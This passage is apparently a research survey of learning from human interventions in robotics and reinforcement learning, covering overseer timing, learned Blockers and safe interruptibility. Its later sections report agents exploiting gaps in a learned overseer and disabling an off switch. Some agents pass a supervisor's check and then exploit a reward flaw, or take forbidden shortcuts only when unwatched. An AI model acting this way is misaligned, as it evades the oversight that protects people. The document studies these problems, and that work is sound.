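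The simulated overseer that responds to lack of progress ranked all six methods in the same order as the real users did. Of the other two, which did not, the one that reacts to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and the one that intervenes at random made HIL-SERL look better. Two tasks and four people are weak evidence for choosing a standard overseer, but the disagreement means some published comparisons could have come out differently with a different simulated overseer.

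On a real robot arm with one operator, Q-OIL succeeded 10 to 50 percentage points more often than competing methods at putting a pen in a bowl, undoing a shirt button and inserting a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two arms. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, while the best competing method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3 of 10 for the best competing method, a difference that could be due to chance.

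RLIF's failure here is hard to reconcile with its earlier success, when a real arm learned to insert a peg in twenty minutes. Too little practice probably doesn't explain it, because the 12,000-step budget is also twenty minutes at ten actions a second, a common rate for such arms. The budget is a better explanation for HIL-SERL's result. HIL-SERL originally trained for one to two and a half hours on most tasks, and it reached some success on a real task when Teegavarapu and colleagues trained it for longer.

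The other differences are harder to rule out. RLIF's original operator was an expert user working directly with the robot, whereas the *Q-OIL* participants watched a simulation on a screen. If they stepped in after several unproductive steps, RLIF penalized the last one, which was no worse than those before it. The comparison is also uneven because Q-OIL needs a task reward, whereas RLIF was designed for tasks where nobody can write one and its own trials had none. Finally, a rival team ran RLIF in these tests, as in most of the tests where it has done badly.

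### Inconsistent timing and clumsy takeovers

The repeated viewings in the GAINS experiment showed that even one person's timing varies. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the robot ignore the best 30% of the outcomes it expects when choosing an action.

Suppose pushing a box quickly returns 10 half the time and leads to a takeover, worth −1, the other half. Pushing it slowly always returns 4. The fast push has the higher average, 4.5, but the robot ignores the best 30% of outcomes. That lowers the fast push's average to about 2.1, so the robot pushes slowly. On the box-arranging task, removing this caution lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points and added an average of 28 safety violations per training run.

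GAINS had less of an advantage when corrections were reliable. On two simpler simulated tasks, where trained programs made the corrections, AWAC, a method that relies heavily on copying good actions, did about as well as GAINS. Teegavarapu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the corrector's skill. HG-DAgger was competitive with their method when the corrector was perfect, but fell behind as the corrections got worse.

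Corrections can be especially poor when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, studies humanoid robots with many-jointed hands. To take over, an operator in a motion-capture system has to match the robot's posture, which they see through a headset, while the robot waits. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hand back or fumble for a while before making progress. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

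In ROVE's experiments, copying the whole takeover made the policy worse. HG-DAgger, which does this, performed below the policy trained only on demonstrations on both tasks, and its robot often hesitated. ROVE instead trains a value network that gives more weight to outcomes better than its estimate than to worse ones. The value of a near-failure then reflects the better recoveries in the log, and the clumsy ones don't lower it. The robot learns to prefer actions that improve this value, so it learns to favor the person's actions only where they help. By contrast, the training recipe for π∗0.6 labels every correction as good.

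Over three rounds of practice and corrections, success at wiping marks off a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%, and at putting bread into a toaster from 57% to 87%. The contribution of separating the stages is less certain. ROVE places its failure penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings equal, lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials out of 20.

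Some teams train the operator as well as the robot. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a written procedure for the operator, because its researchers saw that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well HIL-SERL and a similar method learned. The operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets the episode run out. If the robot goes wrong twice in the same place, the operator steps in as early as possible on the next attempt. If it fails five episodes in a row, the operator completes the whole next episode for it. One operator did all the training using this procedure, so the results are weak evidence of how well a robot would learn from an untrained person who steps in whenever it feels right.

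### A better robot gets stricter supervision

People also adjust to the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 participants to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and to push it towards the right hole when necessary. Each participant saw 64 attempts. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of them for half the participants and 75% for the rest. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but its movements were fixed in advance.

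People missed 11.3% of the bad robot's failures but only 2.8% of the good robot's, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the better robot and let more of its mistakes pass. People also corrected the good robot in 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the bad one. When the arm's movements were easy to read, they stepped in earlier with the good robot too. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

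If the same happens as a single robot improves, the meaning of an intervention changes during training. An early takeover marks a serious failure, while a later one may mark a small deviation that would have corrected itself. An algorithm that gives both the same −1 would punish the improved robot for harmless behaviour. The study compared separate groups watching robots of fixed ability, so it doesn't show how one person's standard shifts over weeks of supervision.

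### What silence means

Several methods treat the absence of an intervention as approval. How far this is justified depends on how often the robot is wrong and how often people miss its mistakes. The error rates from the competence study allow a rough calculation for one participant's 64 attempts.

| | Robot right 25% of the time | Robot right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts heading for failure | 48 | 16 |
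| Failures left uncorrected | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Successes left uncorrected | 15.7 | 43.3 |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that fail | 26% | 1% |

By these numbers, silence is good evidence that the competent robot succeeded but poor evidence that the bad one did. Wang and colleagues report the share in the last row as 4.1% for the bad robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and they advise researchers to trust silence less when the robot is competent. That advice looks doubtful because the two figures don't fit the error rates in the same study. The calculation suggests trusting silence less early in training, when the robot is still usually wrong.

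A person may leave a mistake uncorrected because they looked away, as safety drivers in test cars sometimes do, or because they noticed and reacted too late. They may also have decided that stepping in wasn't worth the effort, which MILE represents as c, or be waiting to see whether the robot recovers. Under the written procedure for operators, silence after a serious deviation is deliberate and does not mean approval.

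Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested how delay affects learning. They trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the expert and the same amount of correction data for each length of delay. Average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. A policy can learn from a late correction how to escape serious trouble, but not how to avoid the small error that led to it.

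They also had people supervise a simulated car on a busy four-lane motorway. The experts intervened promptly at first and were then told to tolerate more, to imitate growing trust, although some delays happened without prompting. Expert Intervention Learning, Spencer and colleagues' method, treats driving that draws no intervention as good enough, and it did very badly on this data. Its car drove faster than almost any other and ended every run by crashing or leaving the road. Many of the steps it had learned to treat as acceptable were mistakes the person hadn't yet reacted to. Zhu and colleagues had already tried to prevent this by excluding the 30 steps before each intervention from the approved data.

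Their own method asks the expert afterwards how late each intervention was, on a scale of four:

1. The car had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to crash.
4. It was too late to prevent the crash.

The answers determine which stretches of driving the method may compare. If a tolerant overseer stepped in during one stretch and an equally tolerant or stricter overseer let another pass, the second stretch must have been better, because the first exceeded a high threshold for bad driving and the second stayed below one that was no higher. But if a strict overseer stepped in and a distracted one did not, either stretch could have been worse, so the method does not compare them. It learns a cost for each action from the valid comparisons and trains the policy to keep that cost low everywhere, including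 in states where no expert took control.

On the motorway, this car failed to finish 34% of its runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, and drove almost twice as far. The gains were smaller at a roundabout. At a junction, the method slightly reduced crashes but did not complete more turns. The motorway result took more than 2,200 interventions and depended on honest, fairly accurate answers. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' answers with the level of tolerance they had asked for in advance, the share of unfinished runs rose to 58%.

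## How much human attention does this take, and can a learned overseer replace it?

In Pong, a person needed about four hours to label enough refusals to train an automatic overseer. Collecting as many refusals from an already careful agent would have taken about 110 days. Learned overseers have fully replaced the person in simple games. On some real robots they now do most of the intervening, though a person still stands by.

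### The labour formula

Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost of training a Blocker by multiplying three numbers:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe, which the person blocked, about once in 166 observations. The Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, and the person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, so collecting the examples would take about 4.4 hours of human time (120 × 166 × 0.8 = 15,936 seconds).

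After about 200,000 frames, the agent had mostly learned to avoid catastrophes, attempting one about once in 100,000 observations. Suppose the overseer had started with an agent like that, perhaps one already trained on a similar game.

| Agent | Observations per attempt | Time between refusals | Time to collect 120 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 166 | 2 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Already careful | 100,000 | 22 hours | 111 days |

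The 111-day figure is based on somebody watching around the clock. At one eight-hour shift a day, it would take 333 days, with one refusal about every third shift. A person who sees so few dangerous actions would probably miss some of them, which the formula doesn't allow for. Even at about 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues give as the human limit, the careful agent would still take two weeks.

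A safer agent's overseer is harder to train because the agent provides fewer examples of catastrophic actions. The agent still needs an overseer, though. The Pong agent, for example, kept drifting back towards the forbidden zone. An algorithm that learns from less data can make these examples even scarcer, because it learns to avoid catastrophes sooner.

Dangers that appear late require even more human attention. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of linked rooms, the player can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, which would take a person at least a year to watch. In the three games they tested, catastrophes occurred from the start.

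Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, deliberately kept catastrophes frequent. They hid the penalty for hitting an obstacle while a person was labelling, so that the agent would not quickly learn to avoid it, and sometimes started the agent right next to the obstacle. The obstacles were easy to recognise, so each label took only about 0.1 seconds. Labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot, which at that rate is roughly 110,000 and 180,000 labels.

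These tasks were simulated. Repeatedly starting a real car that is still learning beside an occupied zebra crossing would be too dangerous, even with a good passenger ready to brake. For real machines, Xu and colleagues suggest using existing logs that contain catastrophes.

### Training the Blocker and moving it to other agents

The Blocker in the Atari experiments was a small image-recognition network. It took a colour picture of the screen and the agent's proposed action, and learned from the person's log to predict whether the person would have blocked that action. It gave each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocked any that scored above a chosen threshold.

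A missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, so Saunders and colleagues chose thresholds meant to let no catastrophe through. They advise starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn the task.

False alarms matter more as the agent improves. If a Blocker wrongly refuses 5% of safe actions, it raises about eight false alarms for every correct refusal with the untrained Pong agent, and about 5,000 with the careful agent. Each false alarm also penalises the agent for a safe action, so an overly cautious Blocker can teach the agent to avoid good moves.

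The person hands oversight to the Blocker once it does well on labels held back from its training. Because the Blocker takes only the screen and the action as input, it can also oversee a different agent. Saunders and colleagues tested this in Pong with A3C agents of other designs, a Double DQN agent, and an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. Researchers could therefore collect the labels once and try many algorithms. But the forbidden zone in Pong is just a strip at the bottom of the screen, and a Blocker for a more varied danger may not transfer as well.

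### How the Road Runner agent got past its Blocker

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while being chased by a coyote, and the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Agents have a reason to lose a life there, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, and an agent that hasn't mastered the second level scores more points on the first.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found a new way to gain points by dying. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because that part of the screen looks different from the rest.

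Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames among the 20,000 the Blocker had learned from, and retrained it.

| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame | Frames per death |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 200 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Twenty minutes of careful checking cut deaths twentyfold, and took far less time than hours of extra labelling. However, the check came only after the agent had died many times, and a real car would have hit people by then. Even the corrected Blocker let the agent die once every 10,000 frames.

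The agent receives a penalty only for the dangerous actions that the Blocker catches. Training therefore removes those actions but strengthens any that the Blocker misses and that earn points. The agent can find these gaps by chance while exploring, without knowing that a Blocker exists. Other classifiers that stand between an agent and a reward have the same weakness.

This is why accuracy on old data can be misleading. A Blocker that recognises 999 out of 1,000 equally common ways to die scores 99.9% on a test set. But if the one it misses earns points, the agent may learn to use it in every episode, and the Blocker will then stop almost none of the deaths. The Pong agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone was a useful test because it was already trying to enter it.

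Saunders and colleagues suggest having the person do more rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes. This would help the Blocker keep up, but it would bring the total human time above the initial four hours.

### Looking ahead before acting

One way to get more from each hour of labelling is to combine the Blocker with a model that predicts the results of actions. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, using two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and one with water. Their system first learned to predict the next state and reward. A planner then generated random sequences of actions, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, and carried out its first step. An ordinary policy-gradient agent later used the planner's successful runs as examples.

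A person blocked unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps, then a Blocker took over. At the Pong overseer's speed, 1,000 steps would take about 13 minutes. Prakash and colleagues compared Blockers trained on the planner's behaviour with Blockers trained on an ordinary agent's. The table gives their accuracy in the water world, with the share of unsafe actions they caught in brackets.

| Steps labelled by the person | Learned from the planner | Learned from an ordinary agent |
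|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% (100%) | 57% (98%) |
| 750 | 85% (92%) | 55% (100%) |
| 1,000 | 89% (100%) | 78% (96%) |
| 2,000 | 100% (100%) | 86% (100%) |

The main gain from training the Blocker on the planner's behaviour was that it refused fewer safe actions. Both kinds of Blocker caught nearly all the unsafe ones. Prakash and colleagues think the planner explored more randomly and so gave the Blocker a better mix of examples.

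The full system also caused fewer catastrophes during training than an ordinary agent with a Blocker, with 7 compared with 54 in the fire world and 22 compared with 157 in the water world. Its Blocker had caught every unsafe action in the test data after 1,000 labelled steps, yet the agent still ended up in the water 22 times, so a perfect test score doesn't guarantee a perfect overseer, even on a small grid.

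Xu and colleagues used look-ahead for a different purpose, to catch catastrophes while they can still be prevented. An ordinary Blocker checks one action at a time, which is too late if a car is already going too fast to stop. Their system, MBHI, uses four learned models of the environment to predict the next several steps under the current policy. Four Blockers then estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each predicted step. If that chance is too high at any step, a planner replaces the current action.

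Xu and colleagues tested MBHI with a simulated puck that had to reach a target without touching a barrier. One version of the puck could stop immediately, while the other could change its speed by only 0.002 per step and so needed about 13 steps to stop from its top speed of 0.025. HIRL worked well with the first puck but could not reliably keep the second from hitting the barrier, even with the same Blocker and the same planner for choosing replacement actions as MBHI. MBHI had almost no catastrophes with either puck.

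This partly removes the requirement that a catastrophe be avoidable at the last moment. It could help with a car approaching an icy bend, if the learned model is accurate for icy roads. Somebody still has to do the labelling and know the task well enough to say how far ahead the system should look. Xu and colleagues also found that the Blocker was sensitive to its settings.

### Agents that request help

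A person who has to watch every step can supervise only one or two robots. If the robot can tell when it needs help, the person can do something else in the meantime. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot request a takeover in two kinds of situation:

- The state is unfamiliar. Several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the human data, disagree about what to do.
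- The state is risky. A separate network estimates that the robot is unlikely to finish the task from here, even if the state is familiar. A ring wedged against the peg it should slide over is an example.

The person sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states the robot has visited would exceed it. The robot takes back control when its own choice is close to the person's and the estimated risk is low.

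Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

burden = number of takeovers × (cost of switching + length of a takeover)

with everything counted in steps. The cost of switching is the time lost when the person puts down other work and picks it up again. On a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human steps per successful training episode. HG-DAgger, where the person watches and decides when to step in, needed 1.49 takeovers and 20.3 human steps. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if a switch costs more than about 38 steps. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is the main cost of HG-DAgger.

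When the trained policies then ran without human help, ThriftyDAgger's succeeded in 73 of 100 trials and HG-DAgger's in 57. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, ThriftyDAgger's success fell to 49. On a surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference too small to show which method is better.

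Ten people also supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game. With HG-DAgger, however, participants had to watch the robots constantly, so they could not play. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier methods, request help when they predict that the person would act differently.

| Method | Takeovers | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
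| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure, but participants still controlled a robot for about half of each session (179 of 350 steps).

A budget is also a poor safety guarantee, because the thresholds depend on how much help the person can give, not on how much danger there is. If 5% of the states are dangerous and the budget is 1%, the robot will have to handle many of them alone. Saunders and colleagues had set a stricter condition, that any system deciding when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that neither a watching operator nor a learned rule for requesting help has been shown to detect every unsafe state.

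Newer methods try to learn when a person would have stepped in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) starts with one or two runs in which the expert watches and intervenes freely. A network then learns to assign values near +1 to actions that differ clearly from the expert's and near −1 to the expert's own, the reverse of PVP's labels. The agent requests help when the value of its proposed action is high. As in PVP, the labels spread back to earlier steps, so the agent can ask for help before it gets into trouble.

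With 2,000 steps of expert control in a driving simulator, this method reached 82% success on new roads, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert itself. The expert was a trained network, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would learn the habits of a real person, who may step in late or inconsistently.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) deals with a different kind of help, which is resetting the environment when the agent gets stuck. For example, a robot arm that has knocked a mug out of reach can't continue until somebody puts the mug back. The paper's system, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise such irreversible states and requests a reset when it predicts one. The agent also learns to avoid these states, because they carry a lower reward than any other state in the task.

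When the person comes to reset the scene, they also label what happened since the last visit. Once the mug is out of reach it stays there, so they only need to find the moment it fell. For a run of 1,000 steps, the system first requests a label for step 500. If the mug was still within reach, the next request is for step 750, and so on, halving the range each time. About ten labels are enough to determine the rest of the 1,000 steps. In a simulated maze, an average of 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states.

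On two simulated tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps. It requested them less often as training went on. A person has to watch much less, but arrives only after the mug has fallen. PAINT therefore suits tasks where mistakes waste time but don't injure anyone. Xie and colleagues also warn that the classifier may misjudge irreversible states that the agent first reaches late in training, which would delay the next request.

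### Programs that intervene in place of the person

A robot that calls for help still needs someone to provide it. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that decides when to intervene and also makes the correction. It works alongside HIL-SERL.

UniIntervene looks for a lack of progress, which also predicted human takeovers best in the *Q-OIL* study. A network trained on past successes and failures estimates a value V, which rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. The system then scores the last eight steps:

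R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and 0.005 is the progress expected per step. A second network learns to predict R, and the system intervenes when the predicted R is zero or more. If V has stayed at 0.4 for eight steps, R is about 0.017, so the system intervenes. If V has been rising by 0.01 per step to reach 0.4, R is about −0.017 and the robot continues. A single bad step among several good ones usually doesn't trigger an intervention.

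The system searches a memory of 120 to 240 past recoveries for the situation most like the current one. It uses the better state the robot reached then as the goal, and a recovery policy produces eight actions towards it.

On five real tasks, including inserting a memory card and folding a towel, the person controlled the robot for 14.6% of training steps with UniIntervene and 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone. Average success was 88% with UniIntervene and 81% with HIL-SERL alone, but with 20 test trials per task, that difference could be chance. The person still had to keep watching in order to handle failures that were unsafe, rare or unlike anything in the memory, and the intervention rate counts only the steps they controlled.

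The value network and the memory are fixed before training on the task begins, so they can't adapt as the robot improves. In October 2026, much of the same team addressed this. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, train a scheduler during the robot's practice to choose among three controllers:

- the policy that is learning the task
- Trajectory Correction, which steers the arm back to a point on a successful demonstration
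- CodePolicy, a program that builds a plan from simple movements and gripper commands, using the estimated positions of the objects

The scheduler receives the task reward minus a penalty for each use of the second or third controller and for long stretches of control. It could still rely on CodePolicy so much that the learning policy's improvement goes undetected, so the system regularly reserves a stretch in which only the learning policy may act. If the policy keeps up with the demonstration several times in a row, the next reserved stretch is longer.

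The results are averages over five real tasks, three of them shared with the June paper.

| | HIL-SERL | UniIntervene | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 83.7% | 83.7% | 89.7% |
| Training steps under human control | 54.0% | 18.8% | 0.8% |

Human control almost disappeared, but either a program or a person was still overriding the learning policy for 56% of the training steps across the tasks. That share fell as the policy improved. On a ring-moving task, the policy's own share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. The person took over mainly early in training, when the policy was most likely to act unsafely, and remained available as a safety override throughout.

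Some of the human effort has moved to preparation. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, so the system depends on CodePolicy, a program that can already do much of the job. Somebody has to supply the movements and task structure it uses, as well as the demonstrations. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* argues more generally that takeovers can become rarer while total oversight grows, because people spend more time on demonstrations, labels, audits and approvals.

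The comparison with HIL-SERL is also less stable than the table suggests. For wiping a whiteboard, Deng and colleagues reported in June that a person controlled HIL-SERL's robot for 30.5% of the steps, but Lin and colleagues reported 63.1% in October. For folding a towel, the figures were 49.8% and 76.6%. Both papers used the same model of robot arm and the same kind of 3D mouse, so the operator's habits or details of the set-up may explain much of the difference. Needing a person for under 1% of the steps is still a large reduction from even the lower June figures.

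## Does the agent learn to behave safely or only to avoid being stopped?

An agent can learn either, and the two look the same under supervision. For example, a self-driving car that waits at a zebra crossing whenever there is a pedestrian behaves just like one that waits only when there is also a passenger on board who would brake, as long as that passenger is there. Which behavior the agent learns depends largely on how the algorithm learns from overridden steps and on which steps are penalized.

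### Two opposite aims

Researchers who use interventions as a training signal want them to change the policy, but Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, wanted to prevent that. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though fetching boxes is still more useful.

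Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written a correct reward, so an interruption gives no information about the task. HIRL makes the opposite assumption, that a refusal provides information the reward leaves out. Either can be right, depending on why the person intervened. A passenger might brake to correct the car when a pedestrian is crossing, or just to look at a shop window, and the log may look the same in both cases. Orseau and Armstrong expect that deleting the interrupted stretches would bias the agent too.

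Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the world. In state s, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as braking, with probability θ × I(s), and its own policy the rest of the time. I(s) marks the states that call for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button, and θ limits the chance that the interruption takes effect. The agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, for any I and any interruption policy, θ can rise towards 1 during training while the agent's own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. The definition allows interruptions to distort the agent's behaviour for a while, as long as the distortion eventually fades.

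Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning with a table of values has this property and that SARSA does not. The difference comes from which next action each update uses. Suppose the car chooses between a main road and a side street. The main road passes the shop window, where driving on is worth 10 and braking is worth 4. The passenger brakes there almost every time. The side street leads to a state worth 8. The discount factor is 0.9, and choosing a road earns no reward by itself.

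| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Main road | Side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one (drive on) | 9 | 7.2 |
| SARSA | The one that ran (brake) | about 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Safe SARSA | One drawn from the car's own policy (drive on) | about 9 | 7.2 |

SARSA learns to take the side street, where nobody brakes. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe SARSA, changes only that one term. They also proved a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable world, though no computer could run it. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can have the property. They excluded scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at two every night, because an agent should prepare for those.

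### Which algorithms ignore the overseer

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to almost any kind of override. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the action the agent chooses is the one that runs. The paper's modified-action version adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a runs in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can describe a damaged motor and, because it can depend on the whole policy, an overseer who checks what the agent would do in other states before letting it act.

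They compared four algorithms:

- Q-learning uses the best next action in its update, so it learns the policy that would be best if nobody modified anything.
- Virtual SARSA draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe SARSA does, and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.
- Empirical SARSA uses the next action that actually ran, so its values include the effect of later interventions.
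- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward. They never look inside an episode, so everything the overseer does counts towards the score.

Virtual SARSA ignores interventions even though it is on-policy. This contradicts researchers' earlier suspicion that off-policy methods ignore interventions and on-policy methods adapt to them.

Of the two algorithms that adapt to interventions, empirical SARSA adapts less. It can learn to avoid places where people intervene, but once it is in such a place, it chooses actions as if no one would intervene. Evolution strategies can also shape the policy itself so that the overseer doesn't block it.

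Langlois and Everitt tested this on a small task whose reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit for an extra point. Before a real run, a supervisor checks the policy in simulation and aborts the run if the policy exploits the flaw there. Completing the real task properly gives a reward of about 2. Q-learning and virtual SARSA exploited the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept aborting their runs and they scored close to −3. Empirical SARSA learned to work in the simulation, where the supervisor does not abort runs, and scored about 1. Evolution strategies collected the most reward, with a policy that passed the check and then exploited the flaw in the real task. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs.

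The low scores of Q-learning and virtual SARSA may be an advantage. Langlois and Everitt call these agents arguably the most preferable of the four, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

### The off switch and the whisky

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built two small grids that show the consequences of this indifference. In the first, the agent gets 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. On its way it crosses a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption. The route takes 8 steps without the button and 12 with it, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid. An agent that leaves the button alone therefore scores 42 in half the episodes and −100 in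 the other half, an average of −29. Pressing the button always scores 38, so an agent that maximizes reward will press it.

A2C, an on-policy method closely related to A3C, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of deep Q-learning, did not, but its indifference to the off switch depended on which action was logged. Leike and colleagues first had to change Rainbow so that it learned from the executed action instead of the proposed one.

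In the second grid, a flask of whisky is between the agent and a pile of gold, which gives a reward of 50. Drinking the whisky gives a reward of 5, but afterwards the agent usually moves at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both grids.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
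| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The same algorithms that leave the switch alone fail to account for the harm of the whisky. Q-learning values the state after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, and it values the interruption square as if nobody would hold the agent there. In both cases something replaces the agent's chosen action, and the update rule treats a person's legitimate override the same way as damage to the agent.

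A designer can make that distinction for the agent by logging the executed action at the off switch and the proposed action after the whisky. Q-learning then treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the override depends only on the state and the proposed action, so it would not cover a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. The table also doesn't show that individual runs of virtual SARSA on the off-switch grid switched back and forth between strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

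### When the blocked action never runs

Both sets of proofs require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. This is easy in the off-switch grid, because the interruption takes effect only half the time and the agent continues walking the other half. A block that always works would make it impossible, because the agent would never execute the blocked action.

Orseau and Armstrong meet the requirement by keeping θ below 1, so some interruptions must fail. In one of their schedules, the chance of failure on the nth visit to a state is at most 1 in √n. At that maximum rate, one interruption in ten fails around the hundredth visit and one in a hundred around the ten-thousandth. Over 10,000 visits that all call for an interruption, the agent follows its own choice about 200 times. A smaller constant in the schedule makes failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Failures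 hardly matter when a robot is about to get wet, but at an occupied crossing, each one could cause the accident that the passenger was there to prevent.

HIRL's overseer is meant to block every time, so the theorem doesn't apply. In the example with the shop window, suppose the passenger never lets the car drive on, and the log records only executed actions. The value of driving on then stays at its initial value. If that was 0, the best value at that spot is 4, for braking, and the main road is worth only 3.6, so Q-learning takes the side street, as SARSA did. If it was 20, the main road is worth 18 and the car will always prefer it. Occasional random actions don't help, because the passenger overrides those too.

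A neural network fills the gap with an estimate based on similar states. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the theory to several agents learning at once, warns that a network may also fit too closely to the states that interruptions push it into. The paper suggests training more often on experience from long after the last interruption, but does not test this.

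Nobody wants the car to learn the true value of a catastrophic action by trying it. But if the car never tries the action, the theorem can't justify expecting the car to be indifferent to its overseer.

### What a penalty adds

Designers who penalise refused actions choose to give up the agent's indifference to being stopped. The car now has a reason to avoid the penalty, which it can do by waiting for pedestrians or by driving where nobody will penalise it.

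Suppose the task reward doesn't account for pedestrians, so driving through the crossing earns 1 and stopping earns 0, while a refusal by the passenger gives −10. The car's inputs include a sensor in the passenger seat. Going is then worth −10 with a passenger on board and 1 with the seat empty, so the car learns to stop only when someone is in the seat. It can learn this without any concept of supervision or intention to deceive, because its inputs distinguish the two situations and the rewards differ.

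Leike and colleagues also built a gridworld for this problem. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives the payoffs as 41 for the safe route and 47 for a forbidden shortcut, with a penalty of 30 for taking the shortcut when the supervisor is present. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Q-learning's indifference to interruptions doesn't prevent this, because the penalty is an ordinary part of the reward.

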